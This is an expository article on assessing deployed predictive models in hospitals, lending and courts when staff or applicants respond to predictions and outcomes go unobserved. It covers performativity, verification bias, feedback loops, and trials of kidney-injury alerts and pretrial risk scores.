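# Judging the reliability of deployed predictive models when people respond to predictions and many outcomes go unseen

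## Why a deployed model's own record can mislead

A predictive model uses what an institution knows about a person to estimate something that has not happened yet. Hospitals use such models to find patients who may deteriorate or return within a month of going home. Banks use them to estimate a borrower's chance of default, and some American school districts use them to identify pupils who may not graduate. Developers fit the model to past cases with known inputs (age, blood pressure, payment history) and outcomes, then test it on past cases they had set aside. Once the institution deploys the model, staff see its output and may act on it.

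One way to check a deployed model is to keep comparing its predictions with the outcomes that follow. The model's observed performance is how often the two agree. This would be a fair guide for a weather forecast, since rain does not respond to forecasts. But institutions want predictions about patients, borrowers and pupils so that they can act on them. A nurse who responds to a warning may prevent the event it predicted, and the database then holds a warning followed by no event, just as it would after a false alarm. This effect of a prediction, or of deploying a model, on the people or outcomes it concerns is called performativity.

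### From score to record

Most models output a score between 0 and 1, which users read as a probability. A patient whose score exceeds a chosen threshold triggers an alert. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes a working hospital where alerts go to a physician assistant who can check on only a limited number of patients per shift. The assistant divides that time between new alerts and patients already in treatment, first come, first served. An alert there makes a check more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and another clinician may check on a patient who never triggered an alert. The recorded outcome therefore depends on the model's score and threshold, but also on how sick the patient was, how busy the shift was, whether the assistant trusted the alert, and whether the treatment worked.

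A hypothetical hospital sees 10,000 patients in a year, 1,000 of whom trigger an alert. Without treatment, 400 of those 1,000 would deteriorate, as would 100 of the other 9,000.

These counts give four standard measures. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerted patients who go on to have the event, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event who triggered an alert, 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event who triggered no alert, 8,900 of 9,500, or 93.7%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unalerted patients who stay well, 8,900 of 9,000, or 98.9%. PPV and NPV divide by the number of patients with or without an alert, while sensitivity and specificity divide by the number with or without the event. An error in the outcomes can therefore change only the numerators of PPV and NPV, but it can also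 change the denominators of sensitivity and specificity.

Two more measures use the score itself. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For a yes-or-no alert, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.87 here. Calibration is how closely the scores match the observed rates, so about 40 in 100 patients with a score of 40% should deteriorate. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a doctor weighing a drug's side effects against a 20% risk may decide differently from one looking at 40%. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Calibration* that developers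 give this property too little attention and that poorly calibrated predictions can harm clinical decisions.

### Two years at one hospital

In year one, staff act on the alerts, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations that alerted patients would otherwise have had. The hospital records 200 deteriorations in that group instead of 400, so observed PPV is 20% and observed sensitivity is 67% (200 of 300). Someone reading the record would conclude that the model had lost half its precision, even though it is as good as it was when the hospital bought it.

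The 200 patients whom treatment saved have masked outcomes: the hospital did record an outcome for them, but an action that the prediction prompted had already altered it. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, have a notation that helps here. Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(1) if staff treat and Y(0) if they do not, and the record holds whichever one matches what the staff did. The other is the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to the same person under a different decision or without the model. Underlying performance is performance against the outcomes that would have occurred had the hospital not used the model. (In the example nobody gets treatment without an alert, so "no model" and "no treatment" come to the same thing. In a hospital where doctors spot many of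 the sick patients unaided they do not, and an assessor has to specify which is meant.)

The direction of the error is predictable as long as staff treat the patients with high scores and the treatment helps. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, where clinicians may book a follow-up appointment for patients at high risk. Observed PPV is then too low and observed NPV too high. In the invented hospital, NPV stays at 98.9% only because staff treat no one below the threshold. If they also treated some of those patients and averted 20 of the 100 events, observed NPV would rise to 99.1%.

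In year two, the model is worse. Only 300 of the 1,000 alerted patients would deteriorate untreated, and the model still misses 100 patients who deteriorate. Staff have also stopped acting on alerts, so the alerts no longer change outcomes, and the recorded PPV of 30% and sensitivity of 75% are accurate.

| | Year one, underlying | Year one, observed | Year two, underlying | Year two, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
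| Events among 1,000 alerted | 400 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Events among 9,000 others | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| NPV | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| AUC of the alert | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A manager who compares the two observed columns sees PPV, sensitivity, specificity and AUC all go up, although all four actually went down. The number of patients who deteriorated rose from 300 to 400, even though fewer would have deteriorated without intervention that year than the year before.

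If staff had kept treating patients as before, there would have been 150 events among alerted patients and 250 in all with the same weakened model, giving an observed PPV of 15% and a sensitivity of 60%. The model's record would have looked worse than in any other case in the example, even though this was the best result for patients.

Staff might stop responding because successful treatment makes the alerts look useless. In year one, 800 of the 1,000 alerts were not followed by the predicted event, and nobody on the ward could tell that treatment had prevented it in 200 of those cases. There is some evidence for this behaviour. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a study of warnings about low blood pressure during surgery, points to observed associations between exposure to alarms that call for no action and slower responses in hospital monitoring. These associations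 don't show that a ward would stop responding altogether, so the complete stop in year two is a simplification. A partial stop would produce the same effect in milder form.

The model got worse between the two years even though nobody changed the software. This is called drift, a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them, whatever its cause. The inputs drift if the hospital takes over a geriatric ward and the average age of its patients rises. The outcome rate drifts in a mild winter with few infections. The relation drifts when the risk changes for patients with the same readings. For example, a new drug might lower blood pressure without making anyone sicker, so a low reading would no longer be a bad sign. The outcome rate is the average risk of the patients who arrive, so it can change only if the inputs or the relation also change.

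The example has both kinds of change. The underlying rate falls from 5% to 4%. If nothing else changed, and sick and healthy patients each scored as they did before, sensitivity and specificity would stay at 80% and 93.7%, and PPV would fall to about 35% because events were rarer. PPV actually falls to 30%, and sensitivity falls too, so the scores also separate sick patients from healthy ones less well than before.

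Drift can have an outside cause, such as an aging population, or the model itself can cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives examples of drift caused by the model. A triage system may change which patients arrive, which shifts the inputs. A readmission model whose warnings lead to successful follow-up changes the relation between a patient's features and the outcome, as happened in year one at the invented hospital. Software that monitors drift would compare the 40% from testing with the 20% on record and raise an alarm. The alarm would be correct by the definition of drift, even though nothing was wrong with the model.

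### Changed behaviour and limited observation

This hospital has two separate problems, either of which would be manageable alone. Staff change what they do in response to the alerts, by amounts that vary from year to year, and the hospital cannot see all the outcomes it needs to judge the model.

Suppose the hospital could see what would have happened to each treated patient without treatment. Changes in how staff respond to alerts would then not affect the measured PPV. The data would include 400 events for year one and 300 for year two, so an analyst could easily calculate that PPV had fallen from 40% to 30%.

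Limited observation alone is an old problem in medical testing, where it is called verification bias. Doctors can confirm some diseases only with an invasive procedure, which they recommend mainly to patients who test positive, so whether the others have the disease stays unknown. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people are screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 of 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 of 60, or 58%.

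Both figures are badly wrong because the biopsied group contains most of the abnormal scans and few of the normal ones. The correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, scales the biopsy results up to all the patients in each scan group. Among patients with abnormal scans, 50 with the disease out of 75 biopsied becomes about 67 out of 100, and among those with normal scans, 5 out of 40 becomes 50 out of 400. Sensitivity is then 67 of 117, or 57%, and specificity is 91%, so the test is specific but not very sensitive, the opposite of how it first looked. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them.

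PPV, however, needs no correction in the screening example. It is 50 of 75, or 67%, with or without the missing biopsies. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this holds generally when the test result alone decides who gets checked. If other information about the patient also plays a part, the predictive values are biased too. The hospital has an outcome on file for all 10,000 patients, but its PPV is still off by a factor of two, because a complete database protects against missing outcomes but not altered ones.

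Correcting for verification bias gives unstable results when there are few missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one false negative instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. A hospital could get the missing results by doing more biopsies, if it could justify them. Banks have a harder problem with the applicants they rejected, because those applicants never had a loan to repay (the problem of selective labels).

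At the invented hospital the missing fact does not exist either. Once staff have treated a patient, no biopsy, phone call or follow-up study will reveal what that patient would have gone through untreated. Write h for the share of events among alerted patients that staff avert. Then

observed PPV = underlying PPV × (1 − h)

and the hospital has one recorded number for two unknowns. An observed 20% fits a model with a PPV of 40% and staff who avert half the events. It fits equally well a PPV of 25% and staff who avert a fifth, or a PPV of 20% and a treatment that does nothing.

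The comparison between the two years is misleading because h changed at the same time as the model did, and the outcome counts can't be used to separate the two changes. If h had been one half in both years, the level of observed PPV would still have been wrong, but the trend would have been in the right direction. Observed PPV would have fallen from 20% to 15%, and somebody would have investigated.

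Correcting the record for the effect of treatment can make it less accurate. An analyst might run a study in year one, find that treatment averts half the events, and from then on divide every observed PPV by one half. This gives the correct PPV for year one, 40%. In year two it gives a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 86% (600 of 700), so the analyst reports that the model has improved enormously. But the observed PPV of 30% was already correct in year two, and the correction doubled it. The study was sound, but its estimate no longer applied. The fraction of events averted, h, depends on both how often staff act and how well the treatment works, and either can change without anyone announcing it.

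### How researchers came to the problem

Verification bias arises when a test result affects whether anyone learns the true outcome. Predictions can also change the outcome itself, but a literature on this problem took some decades to form. In 2013 Paxton and colleagues described how treatment interferes with the outcomes in electronic medical records that developers use to train their models. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, explain the consequences. Suppose doctors reliably treat a certain kind of high-risk patient in time to prevent an adverse event. A learning algorithm gives these patients a low severity score because the event never follows their symptoms in the data. If another hospital then decides on treatment by the score alone, it leaves such patients untreated. Instead of training on downstream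 events, Dyagilev and Saria trained on comparisons in which clinicians or existing guidelines determine which of two moments shows the sicker patient. This approach is attractive because such judgments depend less on who got treated, but it relies on clinical opinion.

In these examples the treatment came from doctors who had no model. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that when a model prompts the treatment, the more effective the model and the intervention are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. In the hospital example, for instance, if treatment averted 80% of events among alerted patients instead of half, observed PPV would be 8% and observed sensitivity 44%. With a perfect treatment both would be zero, because every alert would look wrong in the record and every patient who deteriorated would be one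 the model had missed.

Lenert and colleagues wanted developers to build the interventions into the model. In a 2019 reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agreed about the problem but argued that modelling the interventions directly is not enough. They wrote that a model meant to trigger treatment should predict the "treatment-naïve" risk, the chance of the event if nobody intervenes. This is the Y(0) in the notation above, and the 40% in the table makes sense when judged against it. They also conceded that estimating this risk is far harder than ordinary prediction.

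A deployed model can also harm the performance of other models. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports a simulation of intensive care in which a model for predicting death lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity when it was built after a model for kidney injury had gone into use. The kidney model had changed who got treated, and developers trained the new model on the resulting data. When both models went live together, each cut the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. These simulated losses depend on assumptions about how well staff respond, but assessing only a model's effect on its own data is still too narrow.

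The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something by being spoken. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) dates its use for a field of machine learning to the 2020 paper that gave the field its name. The revised version of that paper, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), assigns each possible model θ a distribution D(θ) of the inputs and outcomes that result when an institution makes decisions with that model. It then judges the model by its average error on D(θ). This covers both the hospital and the opposite case, in which a bank charges an apparently risky borrower more interest and the higher interest causes the borrower to default. The paper also warns that performativity, when ignored, looks like ordinary drift, which institutions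 routinely address by retraining. Much of the paper is about whether repeated retraining eventually stops changing the model (performative stability).

By this standard, the 20% in year one is the correct figure for a hospital that uses the model, whereas Sperrin and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues, would call it a biased estimate of a different quantity. Both views are coherent, and they answer different questions. But the framework also assumes that D is fixed, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. That assumption fails for the invented hospital, which ran the same software for two years and recorded 200 events among its alerted patients in one year and 300 in the other, because its patients had changed and its staff had stopped heeding the alerts.

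## Working out who responds to a prediction and how

A score has an effect only when someone sees it or feels its consequences and then behaves differently. An assessor has to know who that is, because different people affect the data in different ways. A doctor who treats a flagged patient changes the recorded outcome, while an applicant who cleans up her credit report before applying changes the inputs.

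### Why a score changes what people do

In the simplest case, a prediction changes what someone does by moving their belief across a threshold. Suppose a doctor treats any patient she thinks has at least a 25% chance of deteriorating, and she receives alerts with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93.7%, as at the invented hospital. Alerts appear for 80% of the patients who would deteriorate and 6.3% of those who would not, so by Bayes' rule an alert multiplies the odds of deterioration by 80/6.3, or about 12.7. If she had put a patient's risk at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), an alert raises it to 58%, and she treats him. If she had put it at 1%, an alert raises it to only 11%, and she does not. She would have treated a patient at 40% anyway. The alert therefore adds treatment only for patients whose risk she would otherwise have put between about 2.6% and 25%.

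The absence of an alert also changes the odds, multiplying them by about 0.21 (20/93.7). This takes the patient at 40% down to 12.5%, below the doctor's threshold for treatment. A doctor who trusted the model completely would stop treating unflagged patients whom she had put between 25% and 61%. An assessor who follows only the flagged patients will miss these changes in treatment.

Doctors don't do this arithmetic in practice, and they shouldn't apply it in full when their own judgement rests on the same blood pressure reading as the model's, because that counts the reading twice. But it explains why an alert might greatly change care on a ward where nobody has looked closely at the patients, and have no effect where all the staff already have.

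A score can also direct attention. A nurse who starts her round with the flagged patients may judge each patient as she would have anyway, but she reaches the others later, so the alerts also affect patients who never triggered one. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, mention a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial. The non-profit behind it had few staff, and patients waited longer when it served more of them at once.

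People scored by a model can learn from its decision rule what the institution rewards. In the usual account of their response, which Podimata (2025) sets out in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, each person chooses the features that maximise the value of the resulting decision minus the cost of changing. Suppose a bank approves applicants with a credit score of 600 or more, a loan is worth $200 to an applicant, and raising the score costs $5 a point. Everyone between 560 and 600 then moves up to 600. Everyone else keeps their current score, because they either already qualify or would have to spend more than the loan is worth to them. The bank's data would show a cluster of applicants at 600 and a gap just below it. Real data would be messier, because people differ in what a change costs them and, as Podimata points out, they seldom know the whole rule.

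### Five feedback loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these responses by the part of the process that a decision feeds back into. The process starts with a population, from which a person comes forward. Measured features and outcomes capture that person's real characteristics imperfectly, and a model turns the features into a prediction and then a decision.

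| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Students from a group with low admission rates stop applying | The people scored no longer resemble the population |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A student studies to meet published entry requirements | Features and outcomes both move |
| Feature | The measured characteristics only | An applicant opens extra credit lines to raise a score | The same score stands for a different risk |
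| ML model | Which cases enter the data used to train or validate a model | A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to | Selective labels |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate pushes a borrower into default | Masked outcomes |

Pagan and colleagues count the last of these as a loop only if somebody reuses the outcome, for instance to validate a model. Anyone who assesses a deployed model from its record reuses outcomes in this way.

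One lending decision can set off all five loops at once, and their effects need not be harmful. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system in which a sampling loop shrank one group of users from 504 in 1,000 to 89, because people who got no recommendation left the platform. The same simulation had a beneficial feature loop, in which the clicks the system collected gradually corrected its initial underestimate of one group's interest.

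Institutions also respond to scores by moving resources, which the classification covers. If inspectors go where a model predicts violations, compliance may improve at inspected sites and worsen at neglected ones, which is an individual loop. Moving the inspectors also changes measurement, because they record more of what they are looking for.

Two routes fit the scheme less well. The scheme starts from the decision, which in a fully automated system follows from the score by a fixed rule. When a person decides, the process has an extra step between score and decision, and most of the field evidence is about that step. The scheme also covers only one model, while people are subject to several. Liu and colleagues point out that credit scores inform hiring and that pretrial risk scores influence plea bargaining. A borrower might lose a job offer because of her credit score and then miss her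 payments, and the bank would see only the missed payments.

### When people know the rule

A change in a person's features can be real improvement or gaming. Podimata distinguishes causal features, which change a person's true outcome when they change, from proxies, which don't. Improvement and gaming can look identical at the time of the decision. Suppose 1,000 applicants score above a bank's cut-off and 10% of them would default, while another 200 score just below it and 25% of them would default. All 200 then raise their scores above the cut-off, so the bank approves 1,200 people. If nothing else about the 200 has changed, 150 of the 1,200 will default, or 12.5%. If the 200 have improved their finances and become as safe as the others, 120 will default, or 10%. The applications are the same in both cases, so the bank can't tell which case it faces until the loans come due.

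Some of those 200 may already have been good borrowers whose scores were too low. When they game the rule, they correct the bank's mistake, so even pure gaming doesn't always make predictions worse.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how much people would change their phone habits for money. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that imitated local lending apps, which turn a person's phone habits into a credit score. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid cash. In baseline weeks, participants earned nothing by changing their habits. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen payments for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. For every cent offered, participants sent about 24.5 more texts but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier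 to change than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to change than its variability.

The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom the app classified as, for example, high earners, and told some of them how the rule worked. Disclosing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average, and that of a model designed to account for people's responses by about 8%. The researchers fitted the second model's weights β to x + C⁻¹β, the habits people would have after responding, rather than to their baseline habits x. C measures how hard each habit is to change. A large weight on texts leads people to send more texts, so the fitting procedure shifts weight to habits that are harder to fake.

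The 23% may not apply to a real lender. The team had coached participants in how to change each behaviour, to imitate what borrowers would work out over time, so untrained people would probably have responded less at first. Phone habits also predicted income poorly to begin with, explaining about 2% of its variation. But people do respond to real rules. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led households to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the eligibility rule for a welfare programme, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

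People can respond only to the rule they believe is in force. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) study a bank that publishes one model and decides with another. They prove that the bank can achieve a lower loss this way. Having this option can't hurt the bank, because it could always make the two models identical. The result is theoretical, with no field data on how often institutions do this, but it means that an assessor needs a copy of whatever applicants were told as well as the model itself.

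### Clinicians and kidney alerts

The best-tested hospital alerts are for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that raises the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. These alerts typically report a rise that has already happened, so trials of them test how doctors respond to a warning more than to a forecast.

*For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the first randomised trial, in which Wilson and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania assigned 1,201 patients to the alert group and 1,192 to usual care. After seven days the groups did not differ on a combined measure of creatinine change, dialysis and death. The alerts also had no detectable effect on what doctors did, as measured by consultations with kidney specialists, prescriptions of drugs that harm the kidneys and creatinine tests.

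*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that combined the alert with a set of recommended steps for 2,208 hospital patients. This time doctors intervened more often, but kidney function and other outcomes were no better.

Both trials found no benefit, and h, the share of events that staff avert, was near zero at both hospitals. At the first hospital nobody acted on the alerts, while at the second acting on them didn't help. The patients' recorded outcomes were therefore about what they would have been without an alert. If a better treatment arrived, h would rise at the second hospital once doctors adopted it, and a model's observed performance would fall. At the first hospital, h would not change until somebody persuaded the doctors to act on alerts.

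The effect of people's responses also depends on the outcome being predicted. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with a lower risk of the injury progressing but not with a lower risk of death. If both findings reflect the effect of the alerts, live alerts will make a model that predicts progression look less accurate than it is, but won't distort the measured accuracy of a model that predicts death.

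Chen and colleagues also found that doctors documented kidney injury more often when there were alerts, which changes the record in the opposite direction. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients have the injury, and doctors normally enter the diagnosis for half of those 40. PPV measured against recorded diagnoses is then 20%. If the alert prompts doctors to enter the diagnosis for 80% of the 40, PPV rises to 32%, though the model and the patients are the same.

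Averages over several hospitals can hide large differences between them. Wilson and colleagues ran a second trial in six American hospitals, published in the BMJ in 2021, and *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that the trial's results differed substantially from one hospital to another. Effects may also differ between patients. A secondary analysis of the Pennsylvania trial suggested that alerts might help older patients, women and people with low starting creatinine, whose injury develops more slowly. Perhaps these are the patients whom doctors would otherwise overlook, as the threshold argument would predict, but a subgroup effect found after the fact in a trial with no overall effect is only a hypothesis to test.

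### Judges and pretrial scores

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even.

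The first year of cases covered 1,891 people. The judge released 705 of 943 people on a signature when deciding without the scores, and 705 of 948 when deciding with them. The share who went on to commit a new crime was 28.0% in the group without scores and 27.3% in the group with scores.

Those totals look like the work of a judge who ignored the scores. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, break down the decisions in the same trial by what the formula had recommended, and their counts give a different picture:

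| | Scores withheld | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail where the formula recommended a signature | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

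When shown the scores, the judge was more lenient where the formula recommended leniency and harsher where it recommended bail. The first shift alone could easily be chance, but together the two raised the judge's agreement with the formula by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is less likely to be chance. The judge's decisions were no more accurate. The total number of signature releases hardly changed because the shifts nearly cancelled out, but the scores seem to have changed who got one, and therefore whose behaviour after such a release could be observed.

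The last row also shows why agreement is a poor measure of influence. The judge followed 75.5% of the recommendations when shown them but agreed with 69.9% without seeing them, so an auditor who knew only the first figure could greatly overestimate the formula's influence. The two figures are easy to mix up. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, gives 70%, rather than 75.5%, as the rate at which judges who saw the scores followed them.

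Overall, they conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In one laboratory study they cite, participants changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies did find lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63), but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

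Judges also differ in how they respond to predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study in which Angelova and colleagues examined 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by picking up on aggravating circumstances in the case file. Weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, even though such an address predicted little. A court's average response therefore depends on which judges are hearing its cases.

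### Schools and caseworkers

Wisconsin warns its schools about pupils who may drop out. Liu and colleagues report that a 2023 observational study of this system, by Perdomo and colleagues, suggested weak or null effects on student success. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising protocol raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The protocol may have worked because it provided advisers, but comparing a university with a state's schools isn't enough to establish that.

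In employment services, researchers randomised which caseworkers could use a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Child welfare workers have created a feature loop by altering a model's inputs to get the score they wanted. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a system that left the workers no other room for discretion.

### Why a measured response may not last

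Each of these results covers particular people over a particular period, and responses can fade. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Stevenson and Doleac, who found that recommendations from risk scores had less influence on sentencing over time. Trust could also grow if staff see the warnings come true, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in the courts so far and call for more long-term studies. The Dane County figures come from the first twelve months of randomisation, so they can't show whether the judge's extra agreement lasted beyond the first year.

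Alert fatigue is the usual explanation when hospital staff respond less to a model's alerts over time. In one external validation, a widely used sepsis model created the conditions for it, raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients while missing 67% of those with sepsis. Liu and colleagues say alert fatigue could undermine the model's benefits, but the validation figures don't measure whether staff stopped responding.

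Responses to predictions can also change when people's attitudes toward the model do not. A hospital that loses two nurses will check on fewer flagged patients, however much the remaining nurses trust the model. A new judge will have different habits from the last one. If the loan in the earlier example becomes worth $300 to applicants instead of $200, everyone down to a score of 540 has a reason to raise their score, and the bank will be using the same model on a different set of applicants. Applicants also learn what helps them qualify. In a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan.

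Sometimes an institution changes other rules when it introduces a score. In 2017 New Jersey began giving judges an algorithmic risk assessment as part of a bail reform, and pretrial incarceration fell far more than one would expect from the Wisconsin trial. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of the wider reforms that tend to accompany them. If a court estimated judges' behaviour before a reform, the estimate would be wrong afterwards. A court would also be wrong to expect New Jersey's results from copying its software alone.

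### Drawing the path from score to outcome

An assessor can turn all this into a diagram, starting from the first person who might react to the model and ending with the outcome on file. For each link the assessor records who acts, on what, and whether anything logs the action. A hypothetical lender's might look like this:

| Link | Who acts | On what | Logged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule to application | Applicants | What they believe the bank rewards | Final application only; nothing on people who never applied |
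| Application to score | Branch staff who enter the data | Income and employment fields | Final values, but no edits |
| Score to decision | Loan officer | The score and an interview | Decision, but no reason for overrides |
| Decision to loan terms | Pricing team | The score | Yes |
| Loan terms to repayment | Borrower | The interest rate and her own finances | Yes, for approved applicants |
| Missed payment to default | Collections staff | A second model's score | Yes, in a separate system |
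| Credit file to later events | Employers and other lenders | The borrower's credit record | No |

The written procedure is a bad source for the third column. In the procedure, the officer considers the score, but in practice she may make up her mind during the interview and open the score afterwards. Watching a few dozen decisions, or asking officers for their reasons on a random sample of cases, is slow but gives a more accurate picture of what they do.

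The log for each decision should record the score exactly as the officer saw it, the model version, when she opened the score and what she then did. It should also cover people below the threshold, since a low score can lead an officer to withdraw help as easily as a high one can lead her to offer it. Scores that nobody saw should be kept too. The breakdown of the judge's decisions in Dane County was possible only because the clerks had calculated a recommendation for every case, including those where they withheld it.

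A log of actions gives only part of h, which is the product of how often staff act and how often acting averts the event, at least when staff are equally likely to act on every patient who would otherwise have the event. Staff who act on 80% of such cases with a treatment that works 60% of the time avert 48% of the events. If they later act on only 40%, they avert 24%, and the observed PPV of a model with an underlying PPV of 40% rises from 21% to 30%. A hospital that logs actions would see the drop from 80% to 40% and know why the observed PPV had risen. It would still need another source for the 60%, such as a trial of the treatment in similar patients.

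Each entry in the diagram also needs a date and a note of what would make it obsolete. For the loan officer, that might be a new threshold, a change in her workload or a bonus tied to the number of loans she approves. For applicants, it might be a newspaper article explaining how to get past the bank's cut-off.

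## Establishing which outcomes will be seen

An assessor who knows who responds to a score must still establish which outcomes will be available to check it. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core problem, which is that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system that people hope to improve.

An outcome can escape the record in at least six ways:

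| What happens to the outcome | Example | What the database holds |
|---|---|---|
| It never occurs | A bank refuses a loan, or a judge jails a defendant before trial | Nothing |
| Treatment alters it | Doctors withdraw life support from a patient who might have woken | A death |
| Nobody orders the test | A patient with an infection never has a blood culture | Nothing, or "no infection" |
| A limit cuts it off | A shop sells out by noon | Sales equal to the stock |
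| It comes late | A borrower will default in 18 months | A loan in good standing |
| A proxy replaces it | A person commits a crime that the police never solve | No arrest |

Counting blank fields would catch few of these cases. A refused loan leaves a blank field, but the entries for the shop and the late defaulter look like any others.

### Missing and masked outcomes

An assessor can sometimes obtain a missing outcome. A hospital can test some of its untested patients, and a bank can lend to a few people like those it refused. If treatment has masked an outcome, further checking can't recover it, so the assessor has to learn what happens to similar people without the treatment, or how much the treatment changes the outcome.

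In the hospital example, effective treatment made a good model look bad. Masking can also hide a bad model's errors. Suppose a model predicts that 100 comatose patients will not recover, and 20 of them would wake if treatment continued. Doctors trust the prediction and withdraw life support from all 100. All 100 die, so the model's observed PPV is 100% instead of 80%.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether continued treatment would have led to recovery, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another event such as organ failure or a second arrest had intervened. Developers have often labelled such patients as having poor outcomes. A model trained on those labels largely learns when doctors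 tend to stop treatment rather than a patient's chance of recovery.

Shen and colleagues stopped treating these deaths as outcomes, which turned 1,429 masked outcomes into missing ones. They replaced them with estimates from an earlier study, in which three to five experts per patient had judged the chance of waking and surviving to leave hospital if treatment had continued. Models with similar AUCs on the patients with known outcomes could give substantially different probabilities for the other patients. The expert estimates are still opinions, and an expert who shares the treating doctor's pessimism will repeat it. But deleting a misleading outcome is an improvement even without a good replacement, because the assessor can then see how much is unknown.

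### Outcomes that depend on a test

In the cancer screening example from Cronin and Vickers, 385 of the 500 people had no biopsy result. Hospital databases often record a missing result as negative. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that several definitions of sepsis rely on laboratory tests such as blood cultures, so a patient who isn't tested is negative by definition.

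Applied to the screening example, this convention changes the results as follows:

| | Biopsied people only | Everyone else counted as healthy | Corrected for verification bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91% | 91% | 57% |
| Specificity | 58% | 89% | 91% |
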